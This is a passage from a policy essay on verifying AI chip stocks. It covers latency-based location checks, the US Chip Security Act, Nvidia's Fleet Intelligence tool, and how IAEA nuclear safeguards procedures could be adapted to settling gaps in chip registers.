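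A seal protects whatever is in the box, which could be replicas if nobody tested the contents first. A camera covers only the warehouse it is in. MIRI's draft treaty provides for cameras at declared sites, but no agreement yet requires seals or cameras for AI chips.

### Location checks by the chip itself

Engineers can estimate where a working chip is from how quickly it replies to a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), and the message has to go both ways, so:

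greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip's reply to a server takes 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km of the server. An owner can add a delay to make a chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shenzhen could not pass this test with a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fiber, but a reply from Shenzhen would still take far too long. The test assumes that nobody has copied the secret key out of the chip.

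Real networks add further delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

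The check works only while a chip is switched on and connected. A chip that stops responding may be broken, in storage, or smuggled into China, and telling tampering from malfunction is still an unsolved technical problem.

Location checks can cover some chips that owners bought before the checks began. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports them, points out that modern AI chips already have remote attestation, which lets a chip prove its configuration to a distant computer. An honest owner could therefore enroll older chips by installing software, but the owner of a smuggled chip would have a strong reason not to.

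Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that estimates chips' locations from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. The tool then covered more than 100,000 chips, or roughly 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Huang said Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. The share is lower once later shipments are counted.

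The requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed but not to the fake real-estate business in the Florida smuggling case, which was not a cloud company. Some honest buyers may welcome the requirement. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told the trade publication CRN that the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approved for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The executive also worried that the new US rules were "vilifying an entire region".

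### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would legally require checks like these for exported chips. A revised version from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed checks through a "trusted, landmark server" as one option. It also gave American companies the alternative of certifying that they kept secure control of their own chips.

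The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would count as one (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce could therefore satisfy the law without requiring chips to check their own location. The requirement would apply when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not cover chips that stay in American data centers or, in practice, chips already hidden in Shenzhen.

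The semiconductor industry's trade association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing, but Nvidia's own tool makes it hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible. Deployment among willing customers can't show whether such checks would hold up against a government with its own chip laboratories.

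The bill was close to passing in early December but was not yet law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip bills for the annual defense package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to join the package.

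Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a license to operate and a system to verify that license before the chip could connect. A smuggled chip would then not work unless someone bypassed the license lock. The rule would not affect chips built without such a lock.

### Random inspections and certified destruction

Rehman, who has no legal training, correctly objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that owners who know the date can move incriminating hardware beforehand. Suppose an operator takes chips to a secret site for 90 days each year. An inspector who always comes on the same announced date will never find them missing, because the operator can return them in time. One visit on a random day has a 25% chance of falling within the 90 days, and four such visits have a 68% chance that at least one will. Inspectors need to keep the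 date secret as well as choose the chips at random.

Inspections make the chip count more accurate at sites inspectors know about, but they reveal an undeclared site only if inspectors have a reason to go there, such as a power bill or a tip. Nvidia and US officials visit some customers, but no independent inspectorate has a right to enter data centers worldwide.

Certified destruction makes the count of scrapped chips more accurate. An inspector would read each chip's serial number, compare it with the register and watch a machine shred the chip. Dead chips can't sign a message to prove their identity, so the inspector has to rely on markings that a forger could copy. In nuclear safeguards, material leaves a state's account as waste only when the IAEA agrees that nobody could practicably recover it. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar rule for chips, but chips scrapped before it took effect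 would have no certificates.

### How the IAEA handles a discrepancy

Even good records will leave some gaps, so inspectors need a procedure for settling them. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state reports changes in its stock within 30 days of the end of each month and sends its balance within 30 days of a stock-take. If these reports don't match the operator's records, the inspectors' measurements or what other states say they shipped or received, the IAEA first asks the state to explain. If the cause is a clerical error, a corrected report usually settles the matter.

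If the discrepancy remains, inspectors return to recount the items or take new samples. The IAEA calls a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more an "anomaly", a term it also uses for a broken seal or a refusal to let inspectors in. After a stock-take, it sends the state a statement of the MUF for each material balance area, including the limits of accuracy. A state that discovers an unusually large loss must send a special report without waiting to be asked.

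When the state's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can request a special inspection, which may include places that routine inspectors do not visit. A dispute about access goes to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can demand urgent action from the state and report the state to the UN Security Council.

Under the standard agreement, the Board can act if the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. A country's failure to account for its material can therefore be enough, and the Board does not have to prove that anyone took the material or claim to know where it is.

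North Korea's case went through nearly the whole procedure. After the mismatch in its plutonium samples, the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, eleven months after North Korea's first report, the Board found the country in breach of its agreement and referred it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The procedure established that North Korea was not cooperating, but it did not get inspectors into the two sites.

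The Board has also been lenient. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium and separated less than a gram of plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council, because the quantities were tiny and South Korea was cooperating.

### Judging the state as a whole

For its first decades the IAEA mostly judged one declared plant at a time, which is how Iraq could pass its inspections until 1991.

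The IAEA now also evaluates each state as a whole. Its analysts work out how the state could obtain material for a bomb, including through undeclared plants. They compare the state's accounts with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments. If the state has an Additional Protocol and the analysts find nothing suspicious, the IAEA can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without the protocol, its conclusion covers only the declared material.

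Russia and some other countries objected to this approach in the 2010s because they feared it gave too much discretion to IAEA staff and too much influence to the intelligence agencies that supply information. The fear is reasonable, since a judgement about a whole country may be less even-handed than a formula for MUF, which treats every country alike. But the formula cannot account for undeclared plants.

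Chip inspectors would face the same choice. Suppose one country is missing 3,000 chips that belonged to 400 different owners, most of whom have repair records. Another is missing only 300, but it has bought memory for 50,000 more chips than it declared and has a windowless building that uses 30 megawatts. A rule based only on the number of missing chips would send inspectors to the first country, even though the second warrants inspection more.

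### A procedure for chip gaps

Published proposals concentrate on finding chips rather than on settling disputes about them, so a procedure for settling those disputes has to draw mostly on nuclear practice.

| Element | How it could work | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | Owners register undeclared chips once, without penalty | Inferred from the IAEA's tolerance of corrected first reports |
| Margin of error | Each country lists the chips whose records are doubtful | Inferred from the accuracy limits in MUF statements |
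| Alarm levels | A gap above an agreed size triggers a recount | Inferred from limits based on sigma-MUF |
| Deadline | The country has a fixed time to explain | Inferred from the IAEA's timeliness goals |
| Challenge inspections | Inspectors visit suspected sites at short notice | Published, in MIRI's draft treaty |
| Scaled consequences | Penalties depend on the gap and on cooperation | Inferred from the Board's decisions |

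**Amnesty.** South Africa faced no penalty after it revealed that it had built and dismantled nuclear bombs, which made openness easier. An amnesty for chips would have to protect suppliers as well as owners, so the United States would have to give up some prosecutions, and Congress might refuse. An amnesty would also miss some chips. If owners declared 80% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates were smuggled, about 132,000 would remain hidden, enough to perform 10^27 operations in about 220 days if someone gathered them. But after an amnesty, a company caught with undeclared chips could no longer say it had been afraid to report them.

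A country that declares a million chips might state its margin of error as a list of 2,000 serial numbers whose records are incomplete. If a chip is missing at the next count, the margin can excuse it only if the chip is on that list.

**Alarm levels.** Negotiators could base the alarm level on how many chips honest countries lose or on how many would be dangerous, but the two figures may conflict. Under a limit of 10^25 operations, about 800 H100s could complete a forbidden run in a year, while the honest country with a million chips in the earlier example had 2,200 unrecorded removals a year. To keep its gap below 800, that country would have to record all but about 0.4% of its removals. A trial period without penalties would show whether this is possible, though governments might keep careless records during the trial to win a higher alarm level. Basing the level on the dangerous amount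 removes that incentive but causes more false alarms in the early years.

**Deadline.** The time allowed for an explanation should be shorter than the time the missing chips would need for a forbidden run:

| Missing H100s | Time to perform 10^25 operations | Time to perform 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 290 days |

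The time available to resolve a gap runs from when the chips leave, even if inspectors notice later. With yearly counts, 10,000 missing chips could complete a dozen runs of 10^25 operations before anyone asked about them, so enforcing a limit of 10^25 would require monthly or continuous checks. Under a limit of 10^27 operations, allowing 60 or 90 days for an explanation would be safe for all but the largest gaps.

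**Challenge inspections.** A right to demand an inspection may go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to request challenge inspections of one another since 1997, and in the first 25 years none did. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accused country may retaliate. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring a fixed number of short-notice visits whenever a gap passed the alarm level, without any government having to ask. Governments could keep the right to demand other visits when they had a tip about a particular site.

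A country with a small gap might only have to correct its register and accept a recount. If a larger gap remained unexplained at the deadline, monitors at the factories could withhold new chips from the owners concerned, and later from the whole country. That penalty is easy to reverse if the missing chips turn up. Sanctions should require stronger evidence, such as a refusal of access or signs of a hidden cluster.

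The country described earlier, with 1,230,000 chips on its books and a gap of 1,500, shows how this might work. Suppose 900 of the missing chips were on its list of doubtful records. Inspectors would first ask about the other 600. If owners produced repair or destruction records for 450 of them and inspectors confirmed a random sample, 150 of the 600 would remain unexplained and stay on the missing list, and the country would face no penalty. But if all 1,500 were missing from one company that refused to open its warehouse, inspectors should escalate the case at once, even though the gap is the same size.

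### Secrets

Encryption could limit how much a full register reveals to a rival. A government would hand over a list with each entry encrypted separately, using a method that prevents later changes. When inspectors picked an entry at random, the government would unlock only that one and take them to the chip. Arms-control researchers have proposed the same technique for lists of nuclear warheads. If inspectors started from a manufacturer's serial number instead, the government would have to point out the matching entry, and failing to do so would be a discrepancy.

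Chips at military sites would be harder to track. The United States' Additional Protocol lets it exclude activities of direct national security importance from inspection. If a chip agreement copied this exemption, a cheating government could run a forbidden project at a military site. A cap on the number of chips at exempt sites, with inspectors counting them at the gate, would limit the risk. The cap would have to be well below the number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run. Under the strictest proposed limits, this would leave armed forces with fewer than 80 uninspected H100s.

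The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the checks use functions the chips already have and can't read what a chip is computing. It adds that companies would run the process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. This reply is reasonably good for an American export law, though any new software can have flaws. It is much weaker for an international agreement, because China would have to trust an American company's software inside its own data centers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that there were any.

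### A tolerance as a quota for cheating

Some published thresholds for ignoring gaps would encourage cheaters to take chips up to just under the limit. If an agreement ignored every gap below 800 chips, a cheating government could take 799 each year and have almost 4,000 after five years. A company with data centers in ten countries could take 799 from each, or 7,990 in total.

Serial numbers solve much of the problem by letting inspectors track individual chips. A missing chip can stay on a list until somebody finds it or proves that it was destroyed, so the total number missing carries over from year to year. Inspectors can also add up each company's gaps across countries. They can ask about a single missing chip, so they need the alarm level only to decide how strongly to respond.

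These rules don't remove the incentive completely, because a government would still know that inspectors would come if 801 chips were missing but would only ask questions if 799 were. Inspectors could make this less predictable by also doing recounts at random for some gaps below the threshold.

### Distrust of company records

Records from companies with different interests can ease each side's distrust of the other's chipmakers. A Korean memory maker, for example, has little reason to falsify its sales to match a Chinese chip designer's declaration. This check will weaken as China makes more of its own memory. Open software also helps, but only partly. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is open source, according to Martin, so outsiders can read its code, but they would still have to trust whoever put the secret keys in the chips.

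Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at each other's factory gates so that neither had to rely on the other's factory records. American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors were stationed at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams checked departing vehicles that were large enough to carry a banned missile. A similar exchange at chip factories would let each country make its own count of the other's new chips. However, several AI chips fit in a backpack, so inspectors would have to control every exit and search everyone who used it.
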